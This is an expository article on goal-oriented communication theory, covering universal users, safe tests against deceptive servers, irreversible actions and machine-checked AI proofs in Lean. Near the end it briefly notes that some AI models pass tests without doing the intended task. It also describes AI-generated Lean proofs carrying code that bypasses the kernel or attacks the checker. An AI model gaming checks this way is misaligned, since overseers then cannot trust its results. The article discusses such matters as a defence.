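The lower bound for passwords applies when the user has no idea which string the server accepts and learns from a failed attempt only that it failed. If either condition changes, the search can be much faster. The user may share some expectations with the server's designer, or it may be able to infer from one failure that many untried strategies would fail too. More detailed feedback lets it infer more. If the server has a reset command, the user can make many of its mistakes on small practice tasks.

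### Compatible beliefs

To exclude locked servers, Juba and Sudan first considered requiring that some short program can operate the server. They rejected this because the user and the server's designer may disagree about which programs are short. They also decided against requiring protocols to resemble human or programming languages, or requiring each party to announce its protocol at the start, because the theory was meant to cover all helpful servers. Their 2010 model treats these preferences as opinions that may differ between designers, and represents each party's opinion by a probability distribution.

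The server's designer has a distribution *Q* over the strategies that users may follow. *T* is the average time a user drawn from *Q* takes to get its answer to the hardest question of a given size. The user has its own distribution *P* over the same strategies, which reflects its guess about whom servers are usually built for. *P* can be any distribution the user can sample from quickly, so a trained AI model could supply it.

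The overlap *a* of the two distributions measures how compatible they are. To compute it, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each strategy and add up the results:

| Strategy | *P* (user) | *Q* (server's designer) | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | *a* = 0.3 |

The user draws a strategy from *P*, runs it for a limited time, tests the answer with an interactive proof, and draws again if the test fails. Juba and Sudan prove that for PSPACE-complete problems this takes time polynomial in *T*/*a* and the size of the question.

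To see why, suppose the user knew *T* and *a* and gave each strategy 2*T*/*a* steps, which is about 6.7*T* in the example. Strategies that need longer can have at most *a*/2, or 15%, of *Q*'s weight, because otherwise the average time would exceed *T*. They account for at most 0.15 of the 0.3 overlap, so at least 0.15 belongs to strategies that finish in time. The user therefore draws a fast strategy with probability at least 0.15 and needs fewer than seven draws on average, or about 44*T* steps, not counting the proofs. The user actually knows neither *T* nor *a*, so it raises the time limit and the number of draws gradually, which adds a factor logarithmic in 1/*a*.

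The user in the example succeeds quickly even though the designer gave its favourite strategy a weight of only 10%. Blind search is the extreme case, where the overlap *a* is tiny. If the user weights programs only by length, and the server is built for a single 20-bit program, *a* is about one in 420 million.

The model also distinguishes two kinds of password that the original definition treated alike. If a password is meant to keep strangers out, *Q* contains only people who have it, so *T* is small, but a stranger's *P* barely overlaps with *Q*. If the designer instead expects all sorts of users but still requires a random password, *T* is enormous, and the designer can discover this without knowing anything about *P*.

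This method can be used for one-shot goals. Juba and Vempala point out that it does not give good strategies for endless goals, because it puts no finite bound on the number of errors.

### Hedging, and servers for many kinds of user

A user that is unsure which of two guesses about the server is better can toss a coin before each draw and sample from one or the other. Suppose its second guess is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), which has an overlap of 0.9 with *Q*. The mixture of the two guesses is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), with an overlap of 0.6. The time grows roughly with 1/*a*², so using the mixture takes about 2.25 times as long as using only the better guess, while using only the worse one takes nine times as long. In general, a mixture of two guesses has at least half the overlap of the better one, so it takes at most about four times as long, but with ten guesses the factor could reach about 100.

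Juba and Sudan took the idea from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes analysis, in which a poor initial guess weakens a guarantee gradually instead of destroying it. Sudan describes a similar result for data compression, which he proved with Juba, Adam Kalai and Sanjeev Khanna. Ordinary compression gives likely messages short codes, and it can fail if the sender and receiver disagree even slightly about which messages are likely. If they disagree about each message's probability by a factor of at most 2^Δ, a scheme that uses shared random bits needs only 2Δ bits more than the usual average, plus a constant. For example, disagreement by a factor of up to four adds four bits plus the constant.

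The user has to find a good *P*, and the designer has to build a server that works quickly for a wide range of users. Juba and Sudan show that one server can serve exponentially many users. Each of their users poses its questions as instances of a different hard problem. Every message starts with a description of that problem, followed by the instance. The server translates the instance into an instance of the one problem it can solve and returns the answer. The number of problems with descriptions of up to *k* bits grows exponentially with *k*, but the server's running time grows only polynomially.

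All these users must write their descriptions in the same fixed language, so the construction still needs a shared convention, but only for the opening of the message. Juba and Sudan compare it to a laptop's USB port. The laptop stores a long list of device identifiers with instructions for each, and can serve a printer or a memory stick as soon as the device identifies itself. They call such designs ad hoc. In 2013 Juba wrote that nobody knew how to build servers that work well for natural families of user strategies when the goal is nontrivial, but he was hopeful because the task resembles existing work on systems that tune themselves to typical use. His thesis also relates this task to designing good user interfaces.

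### Why some common belief is unavoidable

Juba and Vempala proved that, for a broad range of methods, even a cleverer user needs such expectations. Suppose that a class of servers has no suitable common belief, meaning that for every distribution over strategies, there is some server with which a strategy drawn from it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of making any progress within the time limit.

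The proof treats the situation as a game in which one player picks the strategy and the other picks the server. By a classical theorem about such games, the second player can fix a distribution over servers in advance so that every strategy has at most a one-in-a-million chance of success with a server drawn from it. A user that tries *k* strategies in any predetermined order then succeeds with probability at most about *k* in a million, as long as *k* is much smaller than a million. By the exact bound, such a user needs at least 333,333 strategies for an even chance of success with every server.

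The theorem implies that a fast universal user of this kind can exist only if some single distribution gives a fair chance of success with every server in the class. The best possible time is then roughly the time the user would take by sampling from the best such distribution, as it does in the beliefs model.

The bound covers every fixed schedule, including Levin's search and repeated sampling. It also covers users that adapt their choices, provided all the servers look the same to the user while it is failing. Locked servers meet this condition because they all stay silent. If failures differ from server to server, the user may be able to learn from them.

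### Learning from failed attempts

Suppose the user has a list of a million strategies, each of which sends a single bit per session. The user can send whatever bit most of the remaining strategies would send. If the verdict is negative, all the strategies in that majority were wrong, so the user removes at least half the remaining list. The user therefore makes fewer than 20 mistakes, whereas trying the strategies one by one could lead to 999,999 mistakes.

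This is an example of *on-line learning*, a model that Jānis Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds introduced in 1972. An unknown function *f* belongs to a known class. In each trial, the learner receives an input *x*, predicts *f*(*x*), and is told whether the prediction was right. The learner's *mistake bound* is the largest number of wrong predictions it can make over any infinite sequence of inputs.

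Juba and Vempala showed that in simple cases, designing a universal user is the same problem. They consider multi-session goals in which each session lasts one round and the right strategy needs no memory, so it is just a function from incoming to outgoing messages. The test's verdict on each session must arrive one round later. The user knows the class of possible strategies and sees these verdicts, but knows nothing else about the goal.

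Any learner with a mistake bound of *m* can serve as such a user and will make at most *m* + 1 errors. Some strategy *f* in the class works with the server, and the verdict is positive whenever the user sends the same message as *f* would. A negative verdict therefore means that the learner failed to predict *f*, which can happen at most *m* times. A learner that treated a positive verdict as proof of a correct prediction could draw false conclusions about *f*, because a different message may also have worked. Juba and Vempala therefore use a *conservative* learner, which changes nothing after a positive verdict. The extra error arises because their definition of safety lets the test miss a single isolated failure.

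Conversely, any universal user that makes at most *m* errors is a learner with a mistake bound of *m*. Given any function *f* in the class and any sequence of inputs, Juba and Vempala build a goal in which the world supplies these inputs and the referee requires the answer *f*(*x*) to each input *x*. The server only forwards messages from the world, and the test shows whether the last answer was right. Each error the user makes is then a wrong prediction of *f*, so the user makes at most *m* wrong predictions.

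Both positive and negative results about learning therefore carry over to communication. The main positive result concerns *linear threshold strategies*. These multiply each of *n* input numbers by a fixed weight and send 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, a controller might use readings from ten sensors to tell an unfamiliar heater when to switch on. If each weight and the threshold can be any whole number from −511 to 511, there are about 10^33 possible strategies. A majority vote among them would make only about 110 mistakes, but no computer could count that many votes.

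Juba and Vempala avoid the count with geometry. The ten weights and the threshold are the coordinates of an unknown point in an 11-dimensional space. If the user wrongly sends 0 for some readings, it learns that their weighted sum reaches the threshold, which confines the point to one side of a flat boundary. The user always bases its next guess on a point near the middle of the remaining region, so each mistake cuts off a substantial part of the region. Once the region is small enough, all its whole-number points lie in a common flat slice. The user then continues in that slice, which has one fewer dimension, until only one point remains.

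With weights of about *b* bits, the number of mistakes is at most a constant times *n*²(*b* + log *n*). In the example, *n*²(*b* + log *n*) is about 1,100. The bound does not depend on the length of the incoming numbers, although the computing time does. The result confirms Goldreich and colleagues' conjecture that some natural classes avoid the exponential overhead.

Few other classes are this easy. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even most natural classes of strategies that send a single bit have no efficient universal user of this kind. Juba himself wrote that "very little is learnable in this model". The survey *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) credits the theory with laying the foundation for modern goal-oriented communication, but finds that it can guide the design of only simple systems, such as a server and a printer. This assessment is too narrow for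 the general theorems, which apply to any goal with a suitable test, but roughly right for the fast algorithms.

### The price of a bare yes or no

Longer messages make learning harder because a verdict of "wrong" rules out only one message. If the message is a single bit, only the right answer remains, but if there are 1,000 possible messages, 999 remain. Learning theorists call this yes-or-no signal *bandit feedback* and compare it with *full information*, in which the learner finds out the right answer after every trial.

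Later work has determined the difference almost exactly. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) proves that with *k* possible answers, a learner that can make random choices makes at most a constant times *k* as many mistakes as it would with full information, and that for some classes it does make that many. Without randomness, the factor rises to about *k* ln *k*, which is roughly 6,900 for *k* = 1,000. Philip Long had claimed in 2020 that this larger factor is sometimes unavoidable, but his proof relied on a false lemma. *A note on the price of bandit feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (Geneson, 2021) identifies the mistake and corrects the proof.

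Filmus and colleagues also obtain a bound for a learner with a list of *N* candidate strategies, one of which is always right. The best possible number of mistakes is proportional to *k* times the logarithm of *N* to base *k*. With a million strategies and *k* = 1,000 possible messages, this is 2,000 times a constant, far below a million. With a 20-bit password, there are as many possible messages as strategies, so the logarithm is 1 and the bound is about a million times a constant. Learning then barely reduces the number of mistakes. If even the best strategy fails *r* times, the bound grows by only about *k* times *r*.

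### Feedback that locates the mistake

The user can avoid much of this overhead if its test reports more than success or failure. Juba and Vempala illustrate this with *linear maps*. In each session the user receives a string of *n* bits and must send back another of the same length. Each bit of the right answer is the sum, modulo 2, of certain bits of the input, but the user does not know which ones. Because the map is linear, the right answer for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their right answers.

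Suppose *n* = 10 and the user is told only whether each message was right, yes or no. For any input other than all zeros, each of the 1,023 nonzero strings is the right answer under some linear map. A "no" rules out only one of them, so the user may have to guess hundreds of times before it gets even the first input right. By Juba and Vempala's lower bound for servers that give this feedback, the user makes at least 512 mistakes with some server, since (2^10 − 1)/2 = 511.5.

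Now suppose that after each mistake the test also identifies one position where the answer was wrong. Each position holds a 0 or a 1, so the user can work out the correct bit there. It records the input and this bit in a separate list for that position.

These lists let the user predict bits for inputs it has never seen. For instance, if the third bit of the answer should be 1 for input 1100000000 and 0 for input 0110000000, it must be 1 for their sum, 1010000000. The user never gets a bit wrong when the input is a sum of inputs already on that position's list, so each mistake adds an input that is not such a sum. This can happen at most ten times per position, because sums of ten such inputs produce every 10-bit string. With ten positions, the user makes at most 10 × 10 = 100 mistakes.

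For 20 bits, the bound with yes-or-no feedback rises to 524,288 mistakes, while the more detailed feedback keeps the number to 400 or fewer. A user who learned the whole right answer after each mistake would make at most 20.

The same approach helps with sessions of several rounds. If the test identifies a round in which the user's message was unsatisfactory, the user can learn what to do in each round separately, provided the right strategy needs no memory. Juba and Vempala therefore recommend starting with the feedback a real goal provides and then asking which strategies a user can learn from it.

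Research on large language models has taken up this question because people often correct these models in words. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, consider a learner that must find a hidden solution of *L* steps, with *S* options per step. They measure difficulty roughly as the length of the longest series of attempts in which feedback on earlier attempts never determines how good the next one is. The table gives their results, up to constant factors, and the values for six steps with ten options each.

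| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty | *S* = 10, *L* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | *S*^*L* | 1,000,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | *S* × *L* | 60 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | *L* | 6 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 |

Knowing the position of the first wrong step helps so much because the learner can keep everything before it and work on one step at a time.

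Xu and colleagues assume that the learner can tell which hypotheses a piece of feedback contradicts. A user that does not know the server's language cannot assume this about the server's messages. In the linear-map example, the position of the wrong bit comes from the user's own test, so the user understands it from the start. The user can therefore get richer feedback only by computing it from what it observes or by receiving it from someone whose language it already knows.

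Even when the language is known, a system can misread feedback and permanently rule out the right answer. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) addresses this risk. Its system must satisfy *K* hidden requirements from a known list of *H* candidates. For example, someone looking for a film might reject a suggestion by saying that they wanted one from the 1990s. The system treats "from the 1990s" as a proposed requirement, suggests several films that satisfy it, and adopts it only if none of the replies contradicts it.

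If the system can recognise contradictions but cannot extract requirements, the number of proposals it has to test grows with the number of candidates, *H*. If it can also extract a missing requirement from an informative reply with probability at least *p*, the number of proposals grows with *K*/*p* instead, where *K* is the number of requirements. With 1,000 candidates, three requirements and *p* = 1/2, this reduces the number from 1,000 to 6, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the system never extracts a false requirement, but Li and colleagues also tested their method when it does. It performed better than a method that adopted every extracted requirement immediately, as long as it could recognise contradictions reliably. In a film recommendation task, it succeeded within 20 suggestions in 73% of cases, compared with at most 42% for the prompting methods tested.

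### Practising on small cases

Goldreich and colleagues found a way to reduce the number of errors each failed strategy causes, without adding information to the verdicts. Their usual bounds on the number of errors grow with the size of the tasks, because a test may need longer to detect failure on a large task. But a strategy that does not achieve the goal must fail on tasks of some particular size, so the user can look for failures among small tasks first.

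They therefore allow *exploration sessions*, in which the user practises on tasks it chooses. After each real session, the user practises until exploration makes up about half of all the rounds so far. It works through every possible task in order of size, smallest first. It adds up the bad verdicts from real and practice sessions, giving less weight to those on larger tasks, and drops the strategy when the total passes a fixed limit.

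Practice is informative only if the server behaves the same way during practice as during real tasks. Goldreich and colleagues ensure this by having the user reset the server at the start of every session. As before, all servers in the class must share a reset message, and practice must not affect the real tasks. The method would suit a printer that can print test pages, but not a server whose every action has lasting consequences.

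Under these conditions, the total number of errors with a given server stays below a constant, however large the real tasks become. In the simplest case, the constant is 2*i* times the number of possible tasks up to size *s*, where *i* is the position of the right strategy on the list and *s* is the task size by which practice has exposed every wrong strategy earlier on the list. Suppose the sixth strategy is right and documents of up to three bits are enough to expose the first five. There are 14 such documents, so the user makes at most 2 × 6 × 14 = 168 errors. Without practice, if large documents required grace periods of 500 rounds, the earlier bound would be 11,000 errors.

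The constant can still be enormous. If some wrong strategy fails only on documents of 20 bits or more, the user may have to print about two million different test pages to expose it. Practice also doesn't shorten the list of strategies. The user still has to guess a password, although it can rule out many wrong guesses by printing one-bit test pages between long documents.

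## When the helper errs, deceives or has its own aims

A server counts as helpful if it works with at least one user strategy, even if it misleads every other one. A user strategy meant to work with all helpful servers must therefore cope with deception, even if no server in the class is hostile to everyone. Building on this observation, Goldreich and colleagues proved that if a strong test is safe with a varied enough class of helpful servers, it is safe with every server, including hostile ones.

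### Why a strong test works against every server

The theorem starts from a user strategy *U* that achieves the goal with some server *S*. For each number *k*, a padded version of *U* puts *k* extra bits in front of every message. If *U*'s test is strongly safe with every server that at least one padded version can use, with error probability at most *ε*, then it is strongly safe with all servers, with error probability at most 2*ε*. For example, if those helpful servers can fool the test at most 1% of the time, no server can fool it more than 2% of the time.

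The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that some hostile server *H* fools the test with probability above 2*ε*, then constructs a helpful server that also fools it.

1. A strong test has a deadline for raising the alarm, and too many errors also become apparent after finitely many rounds. One can therefore pick a number of rounds, say 10,000, within which *H* has already fooled the test with probability above 1.5*ε*.
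2. In 10,000 rounds, *U* sends only finitely many messages, so there is a length that they rarely exceed, say 500 bits. With probability above *ε*, *H* fools the test without *U* ever sending a longer message.
3. A new server responds to messages of up to 500 bits as *H* would. It removes the first 501 bits from any longer message and responds to the rest as *S* would.
4. The new server is helpful, because the version of *U* with 501 extra bits always gets *S*'s responses and achieves the goal. But *U* itself gets *H*'s responses, and its test fails with probability above *ε*. This contradicts the assumption that the test was safe with helpful servers.

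Larger cut-offs in the first two steps lose less probability, so the proof uses the doubling only for convenience. Juba and Sudan had used the same padding trick for a single computed answer, and the general version extends it to endless goals.

The proof needs the deadline because, under weak safety, a failure may be apparent only from the whole endless run, which leaves no round at which to stop the run. This is why, for a user that prints without feedback, a test that always gives a positive result can be weakly safe with every printer the user can operate but not with one that never prints.

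The theorem also requires the class of servers to contain the new server. Program checkers, for example, are guaranteed to be safe only with servers that have no memory. A hybrid built from a server that fools a checker would have memory too, so it falls outside the class and the theorem does not apply. Similarly, if a company's devices use only ten printer models, all of which it has examined, the company can rely on a test that a malicious printer would pass.

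### Defences needed without an attacker

Suppose a user's test relies on the printer to report "done". The test works if the printer's reports are true, but it is unsafe even if every printer is helpful to somebody. One helpful printer reports "done" after every short message and prints only if the message starts with 501 extra bits. A designer who wants to admit all helpful servers therefore can't simplify the test by assuming that their reports are true.

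Juba concludes that compatibility can require cryptography, and illustrates this with the device whose network has changed its packet format. The Internet Protocol gives the device no way to check whether a packet arrived or whether it decoded an incoming one correctly. The device can check its sending through acknowledgements, which the higher-level protocol TCP provides. To check decoding, the two end users share a secret key and attach to each message a short tag computed from the message and the key. A wrong decoding then almost never produces a message with a matching tag, as long as the formats and patches are simple enough to compute in one pass with limited memory. The example has no attacker, but a wrong patch can turn one message into another, as a forger could.

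Safety stops the user from believing it has succeeded when it hasn't, but doesn't ensure that it succeeds. With a hostile server, the universal user drops one strategy after another forever, and on an endless goal its errors accumulate without limit.

On an endless goal, the test may also detect a failure only after the harm is done. Suppose a payment server handles 10,000 small payments correctly and then diverts a large one. The referee counts this as one error, the same as losing a one-penny payment. A deceitful server can choose to fail in the most valuable session, unlike a careless one, whose mistakes could fall in any session. To protect a large payment, the user needs a test that gives a result before any money moves.

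### Trials that cannot be undone

The universal user must also be able to recover from its own wrong guesses. In their short announcement, Goldreich and colleagues restrict the theory to *forgiving* goals, in which every finite history can still be extended to a successful one.

Suppose a user wants to engrave an irreplaceable silver cup with an unfamiliar machine that comes in two models. In one model, the message 0 engraves the cup and 1 crushes it, and in the other the messages are reversed. The user can always see the cup, so it has a perfect test of whether it has succeeded. A user that knows the model will succeed, but one that doesn't has no basis for choosing the first message. Whatever rule it follows, its chance of success is at most 1/2 with at least one of the models. If it guesses wrong, it can see that the cup is crushed but can't undo the damage.

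Neither machine is helpful in the theory's terms, because no strategy can succeed once the cup is crushed. The same is true of a printer that jams permanently after one wrong message. The theorems therefore do not apply to either machine, even though both may serve informed customers every day. If each session started with a new cup, the user would lose at most one cup before learning which model it had, and the goal would be forgiving again.

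A small risk on each attempt becomes serious over a long search. Suppose the machine accepts only one of about a million 20-bit commands, and each wrong command has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crushing the cup. A user that tries the commands one by one has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the right one before a wrong one crushes the cup.

Resetting the server may not help, because it clears any confusion that earlier messages caused in the machine but does not repair damage to the surroundings, such as a broken cup. Restoring the surroundings is harder. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) list three requirements for exactly restoring files and databases that an AI agent has changed: there must be a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed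 state. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what a second writer had added since. They also drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible of five classes.

For one-shot goals, the theory does not require success from *doomed* states, in which the task is bound to end in the next step. The user can no longer affect the outcome, for example because it has already sent its final answer, but the task may still end in success.

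This exclusion does not help with the engraving machine, because it covers only states where the task will end in the next step. While a wrong message is travelling from the user to the machine, the machine has yet to act, so the task will not end in the next step. The definition therefore does not count the state as doomed, even though the cup can no longer be saved. The exclusion suits tasks that only the user can end, such as answering a question, because wrong attempts do no harm until the user sends an answer.

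Goldreich and colleagues also let a designer require success only from a chosen set of states. The designer must then ensure that no wrong strategy takes the system outside that set.

### How learning agents avoid fatal mistakes

The theory of learning agents has the same difficulty. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all of this theory assumes an agent can recover from any error. It gives the example of an agent choosing between two actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). The agent can't know in advance which is which, and the user with the silver cup is in the same position.

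Plaut and colleagues distinguish three ways to deal with the risk of irrecoverable errors: assuming that errors are recoverable, giving the agent enough prior knowledge, or letting it ask for help. Goal-oriented communication theory takes the first. Some work on learning agents makes the same assumption less obviously, by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do after its mistakes, so that even an agent that has landed in Hell counts as successful.

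*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gave an early guarantee for agents that ask for help in environments with finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues extended this approach to infinitely many states. Their agent asks a mentor what to do whenever its situation is unlike any it has seen. Over time, both its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the proportion of steps on which it asks tend to zero.

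The agent has to understand the mentor's advice, so the user with the cup would need somebody who knew the machine and whose language the user already understood. Juba and Sudan wanted to do without such a third party.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor but let the agent do nothing without penalty. They prove that an agent can learn safely by acting only in situations close enough to familiar ones, provided its situations keep coming from the same distribution. They also show that caution has limits. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 situations, all very unfamiliar. Acting would either gain 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the agent can only find out which by acting. If it never acts, it may miss a gain of 1,000, and if it acts once, it may lose 999.

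Neither guarantee carries over easily to an unknown language, because both depend on similar situations having similar outcomes. In an unfamiliar protocol, two messages that differ by one bit can have opposite effects, as they do with the engraving machine. A cautious user would avoid the machine without learning how to operate it.

### Harm that the goal leaves out

A safe test detects only what the referee counts as failure. The user that prints without feedback relies on a referee that ignores wrong printouts. Suppose the server is an unfamiliar mail system instead of a printer, and the document is a confidential letter. In session 1,000, this user tries 1,000 strategies on the same letter, and 999 of them may send it to the wrong person. Under the same kind of referee, the session still counts as a success if the right person also receives the letter.

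The designer can add a condition that nobody else receives the letter, but must then decide whether a leak spoils only that session or the whole run. If it spoils only the session, the goal remains forgiving and can be achieved despite any finite number of leaks. If a single leak spoils the whole run, the goal is no longer forgiving and the theorems do not apply. The second version is more realistic because, as Waghmare and Sufi note, no backup can undo a disclosure.

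The user would also need a test that detects leaks. If a wrong recipient keeps quiet, the user sees what it would have seen without a leak. A test that accepts in both cases is unsafe, and one that rejects in both is not viable.

The server also learns whatever the user's messages contain. The referee can take this into account only if the server reports to the world what it has stored, which a hostile server will not do. But the user can report its own messages to the world, so the goal can forbid the user to send certain data to the server. This condition does not depend on the server's honesty.

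Harm to other people likewise counts only if the designer includes it in the goal. The search won't make up for an omission, because the user keeps the first strategy that passes the test. In the warehouse whose referee ignores flattened shelves, the user will keep a careless strategy if it comes before a careful one on the list. The same kind of gap lets some AI models pass a test without doing the intended task.

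### When both sides have goals

The main theory treats the server as "just put there to help users". Juba and Sudan had instead assumed in their second report that each party communicates for a "selfish" goal of its own. They argued that parties without a common language can communicate if their goals are "verifiable and compatible".

Goldreich and colleagues also describe a *symmetric* model, in which the server can have its own goal, such as getting paid for its help. The referee gives a separate verdict for each party, and each party has its own test. A server strategy is helpful to the user if some user strategy achieves the user's goal when paired with it, and the same definition applies with the roles reversed.

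The theorem for this model concerns one party at a time. If every strategy the second party might use is helpful to the first, in the guarded sense, then the first has a universal strategy for its own goal. This is the main theorem with the second party as the server. Applying it in both directions gives each party a universal strategy, but the two strategies may not work with each other. Each is guaranteed to work only with a certain class of partners, which may not include a partner that is also searching.

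For example, suppose two computers each need files from the other and can use format A or format B. The files get through only if both use the same format. A computer that switches format after every failure will succeed with any partner that sticks to one format. But if both computers switch after every failure and they start with different formats, their formats will never match.

They can solve this by tossing coins. If each computer switches with probability 1/2 after a failure, they have an even chance of matching at the next attempt, and the chance that they still differ after 20 attempts is below one in a million. This strategy also works with a partner that never switches, so it is universal for a class of partners that includes itself.

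In general, both parties achieve their goals if each uses a universal strategy from the class that the other's strategy can handle. Every strategy in that class is helpful to the other party, so each party has to pursue its own goal in a way that also lets the other succeed. Goldreich and colleagues comment on this requirement that there is "no free lunch here". Neither party needs to know in advance which strategy the other is using.

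They leave open which classes contain universal strategies of this kind. The question is hard partly because a partner that is searching for a strategy keeps changing its behaviour. The main theorem requires the right strategy's test to settle within a known number of rounds from any starting state, but a customer working through a long list of strategies may take much longer to reach one that pays the printer.

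The symmetric model does not cover bargaining. If a seller wants at least £50 and a buyer will pay at most £60, any price from £50 to £60 achieves both goals, and the model does not determine which price they agree on. If the seller wants at least £60 and the buyer will pay at most £50, no pair of strategies achieves both goals. Goldreich and colleagues set aside the question of which combinations of goals are achievable.

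The model also gives neither party a reason to choose a helpful strategy. For example, a customer whose only goal is to get its pages has no reason to pay afterwards. If one party's goal is to make the other fail, the two goals cannot both be achieved, and a safe test can at most show the other party that it has failed.

A server with its own aims can also exploit a goal that leaves out the price. A printer that works only for paying customers is helpful, just as a password-protected one is, and a universal user with enough money will eventually find a strategy that pays. If the user's goal is only to get the pages printed, a printer that charges £1,000 a page meets it as well as a free one.

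## Mathematical proofs written by AI and checked by machine

A mathematician can rely on a proof from an AI model without trusting the model if a machine checks the proof. The mathematician is the user, the model is the server, and the sensing function is a *proof checker*, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. This is a *generate-and-verify pipeline*, in which an AI model proposes answers and a separate check accepts or rejects them. A proof checker comes closer to a perfect test than any other check that such pipelines use in practice.

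Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular proof checker among mathematicians and uses it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of machine-checked mathematics.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type of object and a proof as an object of that type. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) gives the example of the statement that "*P* and *Q*" implies "*Q* and *P*". A proof of "*P* and *Q*" is a pair, a proof of *P* followed by a proof of *Q*. A proof of the whole statement is a function that takes such a pair and swaps its two proofs. If a model submitted a function that returned the pair unchanged, Lean would reject it, because the first item would be a proof of *P* where the statement requires a proof of *Q*.

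Long proofs are tedious to write in this form, so people and models write short commands called *tactics*, which a large part of Lean turns into the full object. A much smaller part, the *kernel*, then checks the object step by step. If an error in the large part produces a faulty object, the kernel will reject it, as long as the kernel itself works. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, see this combination of a small trusted checker and untrusted proofs as a natural fit for AI.

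The kernel's verdict depends only on the statement and the finished proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is proved, however the model found the proof and even if the model is adversarial. In the theory's terms, the test is safe with every server, and unlike an interactive proof, it requires no conversation or coin tosses.

The test is practical if the user's computer can check the proof. When Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to check them, but his computer ran out of memory. He made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

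Safety also takes more care than a glance at the screen. A submission contains code that runs while Lean builds the proof, and this code can interfere with the check. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. It describes four checks, each of which adds protection to the one before:

| Check | What it adds |
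|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Detects gaps in the proof of this theorem |
| List of axioms used | Detects gaps in earlier results and any extra assumptions |
| Replay of the stored proof | Detects code that bypassed the kernel |
| Comparator | Guards against code that changes what the statement means or attacks the computer |

For the last check, the user writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. The comparator tool builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs the kernel on it, and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file. The kernel can also contain mistakes. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes one that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026.

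### A shared language but unfamiliar reasoning

This case differs from the theory in one respect. Juba and Sudan's user doesn't know the server's language, but the mathematician and the model both use Lean, so there is no protocol to guess. The mathematician may still be unable to follow the reasoning.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until recently the most famous open problem about prime numbers, is an extreme case. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with the company's model Claude and announced it on 20 November 2026. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that he published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional proof, which would have been too long for anyone to check.

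An enormous search is still needed, but the server does it, looking through all possible proofs instead of ways to communicate.

### How AlphaProof learned to find proofs

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe one such search in detail. Their system, AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built for competition problems, starts with a neural network trained on code and mathematical text and on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. It then improves by repeating a cycle:

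1. *Translation.* A version of Google's Gemini model turns problems in ordinary language into formal statements. Over the whole project, about a million problems became some 80 million statements, because the model translated each problem in many ways.
2. *Search.* The network looks at the current state of a proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. A search program explores the most promising suggestions.
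3. *Checking.* Lean runs each tactic and rejects invalid ones. The kernel checks every finished proof.
4. *Training.* The network learns from accepted proofs and disproofs. AlphaProof discards its failed attempts.

On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, the translator's first answer was right only 60% of the time. These errors did little harm to AlphaProof's training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. A mistranslation would matter much more to someone who wanted the original problem solved.

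AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them because a failed search for a proof doesn't show that a statement is false. If it fails on a problem, it is allowed more computation on the next attempt, up to a limit. Juba and Sudan's search similarly gives each strategy more time in later phases.

Lean also gives more detailed feedback than a verdict on the whole proof. After each tactic, it reports an error or shows what remains to be proved, so the search can keep the valid steps so far. It does not show whether a valid step helps complete the proof, so the network has to estimate how far the proof is from complete.

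For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants, many of them simpler, and trains on them before returning to the original. The user described by Goldreich and colleagues also practises on small tasks, but does so to expose bad strategies rather than to improve.

The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. The main training took another 80,000, so a single chip would have needed almost 500 years to do both.

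At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Human experts wrote the formal statements of the problems, but did not finish the statement for one combinatorics problem on the first day.

Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. The remaining candidates needed a much longer search.

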